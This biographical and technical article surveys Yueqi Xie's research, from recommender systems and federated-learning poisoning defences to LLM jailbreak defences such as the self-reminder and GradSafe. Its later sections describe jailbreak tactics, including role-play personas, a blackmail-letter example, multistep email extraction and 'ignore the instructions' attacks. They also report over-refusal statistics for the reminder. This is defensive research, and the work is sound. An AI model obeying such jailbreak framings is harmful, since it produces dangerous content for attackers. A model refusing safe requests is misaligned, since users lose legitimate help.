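# Yueqi Xie: from doctoral research at HKUST to AI safety and society research at Princeton

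## Education, research posts and the change of thesis subject

Yueqi Xie is a computer scientist who studies the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. She earned her doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), then joined Princeton University as a postdoctoral research associate to work with the sociologist Yu Xie. In her best-known publication, *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) showed that placing a short reminder to act responsibly before and after the user's message makes the chatbot much harder to trick into harmful answers. The article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the technology news sites TechXplore and Tech Times covered it.

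Xie's early work concerned recommender systems, which suggest products, videos or articles based on a person's past choices. Her later work mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get the forbidden answer anyway. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT refused a plain request for a blackmail letter to a mother whose child the sender had kidnapped, but wrote it when the user told it to answer as "JailBreak", a character free of moral restrictions.

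For most of a year, Xie worked on both recommendation and the social impact of generative AI. As late as March 2024 she proposed a doctoral thesis on recommendation, but the thesis she defended sixteen months later was about the social impact of generative AI.

### Peking University, HKUST and Microsoft, 2016–2022

Xie studied at Peking University from 2016 to 2020, earning a bachelor's degree in Intelligence Science and Technology, a programme centred on AI. The university gave her scholarships in 2018 and 2019 and named her an outstanding graduate in 2020. In 2018 she won second prize in the EmotioNet Challenge, a contest in recognising emotion from photographs of faces. She was a visiting student at HKUST from June to September 2019 and began a doctorate in computer science there in 2020.

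From March to August 2022, she was a research intern at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Two researchers there, Fangzhao Wu and Xing Xie, became regular co-authors of hers.

Her qualifying examination, an early stage of the doctorate, was on 14 December 2022 and covered recommender systems. In *A Survey on Multi-Interest Recommender Systems*, Xie (2022) explained that most deep-learning recommenders represent each user as a single list of numbers, which they compare with similar lists for the items they might suggest. A single list poorly describes someone with mixed tastes, such as a person who buys both cookbooks and climbing ropes, so newer systems keep several lists for each user. Xie reviewed ways of extracting these separate interests, training the systems and adding extra information about items. She argued that the approach could make suggestions more varied as well as more accurate.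 The topic was conventional for a student of recommender systems, and the abstract does not mention safety research.

### Work on both subjects, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before Xie's examination on recommender systems. *Nature Machine Intelligence* received the manuscript on defending ChatGPT against jailbreaks on 19 May 2023, so Xie and her co-authors must have done the first round of that research in under six months.

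The date of receipt is a better guide here than the date of publication. The journal accepted the article on 28 October 2023 and put it online on 12 December, almost seven months after the manuscript arrived. Experiments continued after submission, since the published version includes results for Llama-2, a language model that Meta released only in July 2023. Xie was therefore active in safety research through much of that year. She had a large part in the work, as joint first author with Jingwei Yi of the University of Science and Technology of China, who contributed equally.

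Her collaborators on the two subjects also overlapped, so she could move between the subjects without finding a new set of colleagues. Wu was the corresponding author of the jailbreak article. He and Sunghun Kim, her supervisor at HKUST, also co-authored *Rethinking Multi-Interest Learning for Candidate Matching in Recommender Systems* with Xie, Gao and others.

Xie gained a third group of co-authors through Duke University in North Carolina, where she was a visiting student researcher from March 2023 to February 2024. The visit was remote, and the jailbreak article lists HKUST as her only affiliation. She wrote with Neil Gong of Duke and Minghong Fang about GradSafe, a method for detecting jailbreak prompts, and about the security of federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their raw data.

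The Duke visit ended in February 2024 and a visit to Princeton began in April. In the month between, on 26 March, Xie defended her thesis proposal at HKUST, the stage at which a doctoral student sets out the planned thesis before a committee. Xie (2024), in *Information-Enriched Representation Learning for Recommender System*, proposed to improve the representations of users and items by drawing on three sorts of information:

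- the record of which items each user had chosen;
- "side information", meaning the characteristics of items and the profiles of users;
- "universal information", such as general text and common knowledge.

She already had a named method for each of the first two, REMI and DIF-SR. For the third she planned to use pretrained foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many purposes. This is the only part of the proposal close to her other research, since LLMs are foundation models. But she planned to use them as a source of knowledge to improve a recommender's predictions, and the proposal did not cover the models' safety or their effect on the people who use them.

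Xie's March 2024 proposal came ten months after the jailbreak manuscript reached the journal and more than three months after the article appeared. It reflected only half of her research interests at the time. She had already stopped working exclusively on recommendation by the spring of 2023.

### The thesis of July 2025

Yueqi Xie was a visiting student researcher in sociology at Princeton from April 2024 to March 2025. Yu Xie, whom she later joined as a postdoc, holds a university chair in sociology there. NYU Shanghai's *Yu Xie* lists his main interests as social stratification, demography, statistical methods, Chinese studies and the sociology of science. He was also writing about AI during her visit. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (Yu Xie and Avila, October 2024) predicted an "AI Revolution" in which the technology would come to dominate economic production and social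 life.

Xie defended her thesis, *Measuring and Modulating the Social Impact of Generative AI*, at HKUST on 31 July 2025. The first part, on safety, covers a systematic test of jailbreak attacks, the reminder that defends against them, and GradSafe. The second part, on people who write with AI, proposes a way to measure how much of a finished text the human contributed. Her stated starting point was that AI researchers and social scientists each had well-established tools for their traditional questions but lacked a combined approach to the social effects of generative AI.

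The thesis has almost nothing in common with the proposal. REMI and DIF-SR do not appear in it, and its abstract does not mention recommendation. Its subject is language models, which were a tool in the third part of the proposal. The standard of success also changed. In the proposal, Xie wanted "more precise and personalized recommendations", which a researcher can check by counting how often the system predicts the user's next choice. In the thesis, she hoped to contribute to responsible AI development and policy-making, and part of the work was to build the measuring tools themselves.

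The thesis combined research that Yueqi Xie had mostly done already, some of it before she defended a proposal on a different subject, so she did not have to start again in 2024. The jailbreak article dates from 2023. She presented GradSafe at a computational linguistics conference in 2024, and the work on human contribution, with Yu Xie among its co-authors, came out as a preprint the same year.

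Xie changed the official subject of her doctorate sometime between 26 March 2024 and 31 July 2025. Her research had begun to shift more than a year before her visit to Princeton started, so the visit cannot account for her interest in AI safety. The visit more plausibly influenced the second part of the thesis, where Yu Xie was a co-author, and perhaps the framing of the whole thesis around "social impact". That phrase appears in the titles of both his paper with Avila and her thesis, but it is so common that the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

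Xie gives no reason for the change in either abstract or in her later research statement, *Measuring and Modulating the Social Impact of AI* (Xie, 2025), which describes her wish to combine social science with AI research and does not mention recommendation. Her selection of papers to represent her work also leaves out recommendation. It includes studies of generative AI, its effects on society and federated learning, but none of the papers on which she had planned to base her thesis. These later choices about how to present her career make the change look cleaner than it was.

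### Supervisors and committees

The notice for Xie's thesis defence lists Qifeng Chen as her only supervisor, while the biography alongside her 2025 research statement credits both Chen and Kim. The three HKUST notices, read in order, explain the difference.

| Date | Occasion | Supervisors | Other committee members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | Qualifying examination, on recommender systems | Sunghun Kim | Nevin Zhang (chair), Qifeng Chen, Raymond Wong |
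| 26 March 2024 | Thesis proposal, on recommender systems | Sunghun Kim, Qifeng Chen | Shuai Wang (chair), Junxian He |
| 31 July 2025 | Thesis defence, on the social impact of generative AI | Qifeng Chen | Ross Murch (chair), Shuai Wang, Binhang Yuan, Jun Zhang, Haibo Hu |

Kim supervised her alone at first, with Chen as an ordinary member of the committee. By the time of her proposal they were supervising her jointly, and by her defence Chen was the sole supervisor. The biography correctly says that both men advised her, while the defence notice lists only Chen as supervisor.

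Xie's supervision changed at roughly the same time as her thesis subject. Kim is a co-author of the multi-interest recommendation paper. Chen is a co-author of the jailbreak article, so he was working with Xie on safety by May 2023, probably before he became her supervisor and certainly before the proposal. Chen was already one of her two supervisors when she defended a proposal for a thesis on recommendation, which is evidence against the idea that she changed supervisors simply to change subjects. The notices contain no explanation for Kim's absence in 2025.

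The examiners in July 2025 were computer scientists and engineers. Murch and Zhang came from HKUST's department of electronic and computer engineering, and Hu from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The committee included no sociologist and the doctorate was in computer science, although Xie had spent a year at Princeton and half of the thesis concerns how people use AI.

### The postdoctoral post

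HKUST gave Xie a Young Scientists Program Scholarship in 2025, one of two in her department. A student in another department received the scholarship in March 2025, according to HKUST's *Young Scientists Program Scholarship* record. If the university made all the awards together, Xie received hers in the last month of the Princeton visit, four months before her defence. She also received HKUST travel grants for research in 2022 and 2023.

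In October 2025 Xie took part in Rising Stars, an annual workshop for people about to look for academic jobs in electrical engineering and computer science. According to Rising Stars in EECS's *Welcome to the Rising Stars Workshop* (2025), the programme is mainly for women who are finishing or have recently finished a doctorate, though anyone may apply. Applicants sent in a CV, a one-page research statement and a letter of recommendation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University ran the 2025 workshop on 30 and 31 October, with sessions on job applications, campus interviews and how to supervise students. Northwestern Engineering reports in *Connie Chau, Vaidehi Srinivas, and Yi Yang Selected for EECS Rising Stars* that 70 people were chosen from hundreds of applicants. Xie's selection reflects the organisers' view of her record and plans, not of any particular finding.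 Her listed research area was human-computer interaction, whereas her proposal had been on recommender systems.

The workshop also helps to date the Princeton post. Applications closed on 6 August 2025, six days after Xie's defence, and her participant profile lists her as already having her doctorate and working as a postdoctoral research associate with Yu Xie on AI and society. She therefore most likely started between August and October 2025. She could have started earlier if Princeton appointed her before HKUST had examined the thesis, or slightly later if the organisers updated the profile after the event. She had previously spent a year at Princeton as a visiting student, ending in March 2025.

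The profile dates from 2025 and postdoctoral posts are temporary, so it does not settle what position she holds at the end of 2026.

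## Research on recommendation and federated learning

Xie's first publications as a doctoral student were about recommendation, and she wrote most of them with her supervisor, Sunghun Kim. By late 2022 she was also working on federated learning, first to make it more accurate and later to protect it from attack.

### How a sequential recommender weighs past choices

A sequential recommender predicts a shopper's next purchase from their earlier purchases and the order in which they were made. If someone buys a tent, then a novel, then a sleeping bag, a camping stove is a better guess than a second novel, so the model should give the tent and the sleeping bag more weight than the book.

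By 2022 the leading models did this weighing with attention, the same mechanism that language models use. The model represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns in training, and derives a query, a key and a value from it, which are also vectors. Multiplying one item's query by another item's key gives a score for how relevant the second item is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The model then takes a weighted average of the values to summarize the shopper's history, and compares this summary with every item in the catalogue.

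In the example, suppose the sleeping bag's scores for the tent, the novel and itself are all 1, so each item gets a third of the weight. If the model also uses the items' categories and adds 2 points for a match, the scores become 3, 1 and 3, and the weights become 47%, 6% and 47%.

Category is a piece of side information. Researchers agreed that it ought to help, but disagreed about where in the calculation to put it.

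### Decoupled side information fusion

Many earlier models merged the item and category vectors before computing attention, often by adding them. Xie, Zhou and Kim (2022), in *Decoupled Side Information Fusion for Sequential Recommendation*, argued that these models merged the vectors too early. They presented the paper in July 2022 at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. Peilin Zhou, who worked at the Korean AI company Upstage, contributed equally with Xie.

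Let $R$ be a table with one row for each item in the history, where each row is a merged vector. The attention scores in the earlier models are

$$A_{\text{early}} = (RW_Q)(RW_K)^\top,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices that turn the rows into queries and keys. If every row is an item vector plus a category vector, multiplying this out gives four kinds of term: item with item, category with category, and two that cross item with category. The cross terms compare, say, one particular tent with the category "books". There is seldom a reason to do that, and Xie and her co-authors thought it added random disturbance to the scores.

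They also objected that merging limits the rank of the score matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it can hold. If queries and keys have length $d_h$, the rank of $A_{\text{early}}$ can never exceed $d_h$. Take the smallest case, $d_h = 1$, with a history of one tent and one novel. The matrix in which each item matches only itself has rank 2, so a single attention calculation cannot produce it, but the sum of two can:

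$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their model, DIF-SR, works on this principle. It computes one set of scores from the item vectors $E$ and a separate set from the vectors $F_j$ of each attribute, then combines them. With addition, the simplest way of combining them, the scores are

$$A_{\text{DIF}} = (EW_Q)(EW_K)^\top + \sum_{j=1}^{p}(F_jW_Q^{(j)})(F_jW_K^{(j)})^\top.$$

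The cross terms are gone, and the rank can reach $d_h$ plus the corresponding lengths for all $p$ attributes. The values come from the item vectors alone, so a category can change how much weight the tent gets but not the tent's representation. The model is also trained to predict the attributes of the next item, which adds useful side information to its summary of the history.

The rank argument is mathematically sound but probably matters little for most of the users in the tests. The average user had only eight to ten recorded actions, and a score matrix for ten items has rank at most ten whichever method produces it. Xie and her co-authors set $d_h$ to at least 32, so the limit could only affect much longer histories. A third argument is that when a model adds vectors together, they all receive the same correction at each training step, which makes it harder to learn how much each one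 matters. This applies to plain addition, but the simplest early-merging model in the experiments joined the vectors end to end. Removing the cross terms therefore seems more likely to explain the improvement.

The researchers tested DIF-SR on three sets of Amazon reviews (beauty products, sports goods and toys) and one of Yelp reviews of businesses. The side information was each item's category and its position in the user's history. The researchers hid each user's last item, had the models rank the whole catalogue, and counted how often the hidden item came in the top 20. They compared DIF-SR with nine other models. GRU4Rec, Caser, BERT4Rec and SASRec used only the sequence of items. The other five, which also used side information, were S³-Rec, ICAI-SR, NOVA, and versions of GRU4Rec and SASRec that merged this information early.

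| Dataset | Users | Best earlier model | DIF-SR | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 22,363 | 12.37% (NOVA) | 12.84% | 3.8% |
| Sports | 35,598 | 7.73% (SASRec) | 8.00% | 3.5% |
| Toys | 19,412 | 13.49% (S³-Rec) | 13.82% | 2.4% |
| Yelp | 30,499 | 9.64% (NOVA) | 10.03% | 4.0% |

The gains are small but consistent, and DIF-SR also came first on the paper's other three measures. In a test of the model's components, the full system beat a version without them by a much larger margin, 29% to 51%. However, that version, which merged side information early, was a weak baseline. On Yelp it did worse than SASRec, which ignores categories. DIF-SR scored 10.03% on Yelp with categories and 9.54% without them, which gives a fairer estimate of what categories add.

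Luo, Zhang and colleagues re-ran DIF-SR on the same four datasets in *Time-Aware Adaptive Side Information Fusion for Sequential Recommendation* (2025). DIF-SR still beat NOVA and S³-Rec by 1% to 3%, but the paper's own newer model beat DIF-SR by 9% to 25%.

### Atten-Mixer and the Microsoft connection

Xie also contributed to *Efficiently Leveraging Multi-level User Intent for Session-based Recommendation via Atten-Mixer Network* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which improved recommendations by removing part of the model. The paper covers websites that have only a visitor's last few clicks to work from. Many researchers were using graph neural networks for this task. These networks represent the session as a graph, with items as points and clicks as links, and pass information along the links. A second part, the readout, then condenses everything into one summary.

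To find out which part of existing models mattered most, the team trained them with a technique that pushes unimportant parameters towards zero. The parameters for passing information along the graph shrank almost to zero, while many of those in the readout remained. This is probably because sessions are short. In one dataset, from the shopping site Diginetica, almost 70% of sessions never repeat an item, so the graph is often just a line.

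The team removed the graph step and built a stronger readout, Atten-Mixer. It forms separate queries from the last item, the last two, the last three, and so on, then blends their attention weights. Combining items can make a shopper's intent clearer, as a bridal gown followed by a veil suggests a wedding more clearly than either does alone. On the Diginetica dataset, Atten-Mixer placed the correct item in its top 20 in 55.7% of cases, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier model. It also outperformed earlier models on data from Gowalla, a location check-in service, and the music site Last.fm.

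Another comparison in the same paper is better evidence that the graph step was redundant. When the team attached the new readout to SR-GNN, an established graph model, the combination scored 55.7% on Diginetica, the same as Atten-Mixer without any graph. The combination did slightly worse than Atten-Mixer on Gowalla and Last.fm. Atten-Mixer trained over seven times faster than the slowest graph model on Diginetica, but took about as long as the fastest.

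The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at WSDM 2023, a conference on web search and data mining. HKUST's *Best paper Award* record lists Xie as a recipient in March 2023. She was the fourth of nine authors, after Peiyan Zhang, Jiayan Guo and Chaozhuo Li, who are listed as equal contributors. The award is therefore weaker evidence of her own work than DIF-SR is.

Two co-authors, Li and Xing Xie, were at Microsoft Research Asia, and the paper went online in June 2022, during Yueqi Xie's internship there. But the paper lists only HKUST as her affiliation, and the method had been running on a shopping service since April 2021, almost a year before the internship began. The project evidently did not come out of the internship, though she may have worked on the paper during it.

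REMI, the multi-interest method from her thesis proposal, may also have begun during her internship. Xie and colleagues, including Zhou and Microsoft's Fangzhao Wu, released it in February 2023, six months after she left. The timing and Wu's involvement fit the internship but don't prove that she began the work there. In the team's tests on a dataset of books, adding REMI to three existing multi-interest models raised the share of relevant items in the top 20 by between 20% and 48%.

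### What the benchmarks leave out

Apart from the award, all the results so far come from offline tests, which replay old records. These tests are inexpensive to run and let researchers compare many models on the same data. They measure how well a model predicts what people went on to do, which is only part of what makes a recommendation good. If a model suggests a stove that the shopper would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a failure. Nor can the tests show whether people were happy with their choices, or how their habits would change over months of use. The DIF-SR data had further gaps. The Amazon records contain only reviews, so they miss purchases nobody reviewed, and the researchers removed users and items with fewer than five actions, which excludes newcomers.

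Model rankings also depend on how the models are tested. BERT4Rec's creators presented it as an improvement on SASRec, but it did clearly worse in the DIF-SR experiments, where models had to rank the whole catalogue instead of a sample weighted towards popular items. Betello, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducible Analysis of Sequential Recommender Systems*, found that poor reproducibility had led to inconsistent statements across papers. DIF-SR is easier to check than many models because its code is public, although Xie and colleagues warn that matching their scores takes some tuning.

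Atten-Mixer is the exception, since the team also tested it on live traffic. Over one week, with millions of page views a day, it raised the service's "top business metrics" by 1.5%. This is evidence that users behaved differently, but the paper does not specify the metrics, and a week is too short to reveal lasting effects. The live version also added the new readout to an existing graph model, so the trial did not test the paper's main idea of removing the graph.

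### Federated learning

Recommenders like these normally train on records gathered in one place. In federated learning, a server instead sends the current model to participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only the changes, which the server averages before starting another round.

Averaging works badly when participants hold very different data, because their changes pull the model in different directions. Xie was one of three joint first authors of *DYNAFED* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which addresses this problem, and Kim and Qifeng Chen were co-authors. In this method, the server learns from the path the shared model takes. It saves copies of the model from the first 20 rounds, then creates a small set of artificial examples that would move a model along the same path. In every later round it uses these examples to correct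 the average. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 39% to 66% when the data was most unevenly spread.

Xie's next federated learning project reused this idea for security. In a model poisoning attack, someone who controls some of the participants sends the server fabricated changes, either to ruin the model or to plant a hidden fault. Most defences look for changes that differ from the rest, which fails if honest participants have very different data or if the attackers are in the majority. *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, instead checks separately for each participant whether real training could have produced its changes.

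For each participant, the server keeps about ten artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them reproduces the update as closely as possible. If $g$ is the update that arrived and $\hat{g}$ is the best reconstruction, the error is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{g} - g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

An error of 0 means a perfect match, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting no change. Honest updates usually had errors between 0 and 0.3 because they came from training on real examples, while fabricated ones had errors between 0.7 and 1. The server permanently excludes any participant whose error exceeds 0.6.

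The researchers simulated 100 participants, 28 of them malicious, on three image datasets with seven known attacks. The defence caught every attacker the first time that attacker took part and never excluded an honest participant. One attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 22% without a defence, but only to 61% with it. In further CIFAR-10 tests, detection stayed perfect even with 72 attackers out of 100.

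This perfect record applies only to fabricated updates. An attacker can instead train on deliberately mislabelled data, which the defence cannot detect because the update comes from real training. Xie and her co-authors tested such an attack, amplified as far as possible without crossing the threshold, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost 15 percentage points, to 47%. They considered this a small threat compared with model poisoning, but a loss of that size would matter in most applications.

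The defence also raises a privacy question. The DynaFed team had argued that their artificial examples were safe partly because they reflected all participants' combined data. FedREDefense builds a separate set of examples from each participant's updates, so that argument does not apply to it.

Xie, Fang and Gong also published a new attack on federated learning at CVPR 2025, a major computer vision conference.

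## Experiments on defending chatbots against jailbreaks

Xie's research on jailbreaks follows the same design as her work on poisoning attacks in federated learning. She and her co-authors collect known attacks and count how often they succeed before and after adding a defence. One of her two main defences, the self-reminder, only adds text around the user's message, so anyone who builds on a chatbot can use it. The other, GradSafe, examines how a model's parameters respond to the message, which requires a copy of the model.

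### The self-reminder

The reminder opens with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content", followed by an instruction to answer responsibly. The closing passage repeats the instruction. Xie and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people use cues to hold themselves to an intended behaviour. The attacks also suggested it, since 57 of the 58 jailbreak prompts in the study assigned ChatGPT a character exempt from the usual rules. If assigning a role can change the model's behaviour, an instruction outside the user's message might assign it a responsible role first.

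According to the article's statement of contributions, Yueqi Xie and Fangzhao Wu of Microsoft Research Asia conceived the idea, and Jingwei Yi and Jiawei Shao implemented the models and ran the experiments. Those four analysed the results, and they wrote the article with Justin Curl and Lingjuan Lyu. Qifeng Chen and Microsoft's Xing Xie coordinated the project. This part of the collaboration began after Yueqi Xie's internship at Microsoft.

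The team started with 76 jailbreak prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat. They dropped two that needed manual editing and kept the 58 that worked more than 20% of the time on ChatGPT without a defence. They combined each prompt with each of ten harmful instructions, which gave 580 test cases. Some instructions asked for misinformation, such as fake news, and others for openly harmful material, such as malicious software. The team ran the tests five times. They used two automatic checks to determine whether each attack had succeeded, and a person decided the cases where the checks disagreed.

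| Model (2023 versions) | Attack success without reminder | With reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The team had discarded prompts that rarely worked on ChatGPT, so the 67% figure is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. This selection probably also makes ChatGPT look more vulnerable to jailbreaks, relative to GPT-4 and Llama-2, than it was. It matters less when comparing the same model with and without the reminder, which had a large effect on every model except Vicuna.

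Vicuna is an open model that its developers trained from Meta's Llama with little attention to human values. Xie and her co-authors concluded that a reminder helps only if the model has already learned those values. This was no more than a reasonable guess, because the experiment included just one such model. Vicuna might instead have been worse at following instructions placed around a message.

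The reminder also worked less well against requests for misinformation than against openly harmful ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that words such as "blackmail" make the harmful requests easier to recognize, and that developers may have focused on such requests in safety training. With the reminder, GPT-4 resisted every attack for five of the ten instructions, but 13% to 15% of attacks still succeeded for two others.

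In further tests on ChatGPT, either passage alone gave less protection than the pair, and the opening passage protected better than the closing one. A reminder phrased as praise worked slightly better than a plain one. The team also had GPT-4 repeatedly revise the wording, using examples of failure from a separate set of 370 attacks, and the resulting reminder was highly effective.

### Costs and limits of the reminder

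The team ran twelve standard language tests to see whether the reminder made ChatGPT worse at ordinary work. Most scores barely changed. The largest loss was on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%, possibly because the more cautious model chose "neither" too often. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score rose from 79.88 to 82.64.

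None of the twelve tests was designed to measure a more obvious risk, which is that a model instructed to be responsible may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Xie and coauthors did acknowledge that they could not check every type of request, and that the reminder made ChatGPT pad its answers with statements about its responsibilities.

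They also wrote two attacks against the reminder, each telling ChatGPT to ignore the instructions around the message. The defence generally held, but this was a mild test because they tried only two attacks of their own, and a determined attacker could try hundreds.

The reminder had a clearer weakness against attacks on privacy. The team counted how often ChatGPT gave out email addresses from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. For addresses at Enron itself, the reminder reduced the success of a simple jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%, but it reduced the success of an attack that built up to the request over several steps only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Some of the addresses were wrong, but 46.4% of these multistep attempts still produced the correct one.

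Xie and her seven co-authors called the reminder a "promising first attempt". They hoped that future studies would "prioritize the safety of LLMs rather than solely focusing on performance", to prevent possibly disastrous consequences for society. This is a clear published statement of Xie's view of research priorities, although a shared one. The view is moderate, since they asked researchers to change their emphasis but did not call for limits on building the models.

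### GradSafe

The reminder relies on the model to resist a jailbreak while answering it. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ACL conference, instead tries to detect harmful prompts before the model answers. Xie, the first author, worked with Renjie Pi of HKUST and with Minghong Fang and Neil Gong, her co-authors on federated learning. They also wanted the method to screen the examples that customers submit when they pay to have a model retrained, since a few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training.

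GradSafe pairs the user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. Training would use the gradient to update the model, but GradSafe leaves the model unchanged. "Sure" is a normal reply to a request for a cake recipe, but making it more likely as a reply to a harmful request would mean undoing some of the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues therefore expected the gradients for harmful prompts to point in the same direction for some of the same parameters, even when the prompts were on quite different topics.

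To find those parameters, they needed only two harmful prompts and two harmless ones. They cut the gradients into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column from one of the model's tables of parameters. They compared slices by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The procedure for each slice was:

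1. Average the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference.
2. Measure how similar each of the four prompts is to that reference.
3. Subtract the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones, and keep the slice if the gap is greater than 1.

Suppose a tiny model has just three slices.

| Slice | Average similarity, harmful prompts | Average similarity, harmless prompts | Gap | Keep? |
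|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | No |
| C | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 | Yes |

Slice B responds almost as strongly to harmless prompts as to harmful ones, so it is useless for detecting harmful prompts. The threshold is strict because similarity cannot exceed 1, so a gap greater than 1 is possible only when the harmless prompts have a negative average. About 8% of slices qualified in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 that the team used.

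The score of a new prompt $x$ is its average similarity to the reference over the slices kept:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\cos\big(g_k(x),\, r_k\big).$$

Here $K$ is the set of kept slices, $g_k(x)$ is the prompt's gradient on slice $k$, and $r_k$ is the reference for that slice. GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25. In the toy model, a request for a fake news story might have similarities of 0.6 on slice A and 0.2 on slice C. The average is 0.4, so GradSafe flags the request. A request for a pasta recipe might have similarities of −0.3 and 0.1, which average −0.1, so it passes.

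The team tested GradSafe on two datasets. ToxicChat contains real messages from chatbot users, and XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, written to identify models that refuse too much. The next-best detector was Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 trained on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe content. The team scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. The area summarises both across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. GradSafe, which uses Llama-2 without retraining it, scored 0.755 on ToxicChat, against 0.635 for Llama Guard, and 0.936 on XSTest, against 0.889.

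GPT-4 answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so the team compared it with GradSafe by F1, which balances precision and recall at a single threshold. GPT-4 scored higher on XSTest (0.921 to 0.900), while GradSafe scored higher on ToxicChat (0.707 to 0.604) but still missed a third of the unsafe messages there. GradSafe's performance also depended on the choice of reference prompts. When the team drew two harmful prompts at random from a pool of ten, the average XSTest area fell to 0.911 and varied noticeably between draws. Using all ten gave 0.932.

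Neither dataset is mainly a test of jailbreaks. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are short and fairly direct, and ToxicChat covers many kinds of toxic messages, including jailbreaks. The paper uses "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so its results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than its subtitle about detecting "jailbreak prompts" suggests.

GradSafe needs the model's weights because computing a gradient means tracing the error back through the model's layers. Companies that sell access to a closed model normally return only its output, so Xie and her co-authors could not try GradSafe on GPT-4. OpenAI could do so, and anyone else could use an open model such as Llama-2 to screen messages before they reach a closed one, though this would require running a second model.

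The method also needs a model with safety training. On a version of Llama-2 without it, the XSTest area dropped from 0.936 to 0.574. Random flagging would score about 0.44 on that dataset, so GradSafe had lost most of its advantage over it. Xie and colleagues had expected this, since the gradients are informative only if the model has safety training that answering "Sure" to a harmful prompt would undo.

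### Hidden instructions and multimodal models

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who hides instructions in material that the chatbot reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* provides a common test of how well models resist these injections, along with defences. Jingwei Yi and Yueqi Xie were joint first authors of the paper, which came out as a preprint in 2023 and appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2025. Their co-authors included Wu and Xing Xie, who also worked with Yueqi Xie on her paper about human contribution to AI-assisted writing.

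Xie had a smaller part in *MLLM-Protector*, which the team presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2024. It aims to ensure the safety of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, without hurting their performance. Renjie Pi and two others were joint first authors, and Xie was fourth of nine.

### Later tests of the reminder

The models in the 2023 experiments are now out of date, but researchers still use the reminder as a point of comparison. *Beyond the Prompt* (November 2026) includes it among the baselines in a study of diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them strictly in order. The paper keeps the original wording, so these models are also instructed to be "a responsible ChatGPT".

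Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defences on two small open models in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). On Llama-3.1-8B, nine types of jailbreak succeeded 34.00% of the time on average without a defence and 6.44% with the reminder. This 81% reduction was larger than the one for ChatGPT in 2023. Eight other defences did better, though one of these also refused every harmless prompt in a separate test.

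Later tests showed that the reminder can make models refuse safe requests, a risk the 2023 tests had missed. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 8% of the safe prompts in XSTest without the reminder and 22% with it. On the newer Qwen3.5-4B, wrongful refusals rose only from 2.4% to 4.8%, while harmful answers to the unsafe prompts fell from 3.67% to 1.01%, or from about seven prompts to two. When Mia and colleagues combined safety, usefulness and efficiency into one score, the reminder scored highest on Qwen, at 86.8. Qwen scored 84.5 with no defence because it already refused most harmful requests.

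Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, which tested five open models on direct harmful questions, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.0% of the questions with the reminder and 7.5% without it. Mistral's rate hardly changed, and the rates for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2 rose by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Each rise amounts to a handful of answers, so these results are better evidence of no effect than of harm.

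The model's safety training seems to explain part of this variation. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reported that the reminder lowered attack success by at most 16% and had little effect on models with poor safety awareness. This fits the Vicuna result and makes the 2023 explanation more convincing. However, all three comparisons used small open models, and the much larger commercial systems of late 2026 may respond differently.

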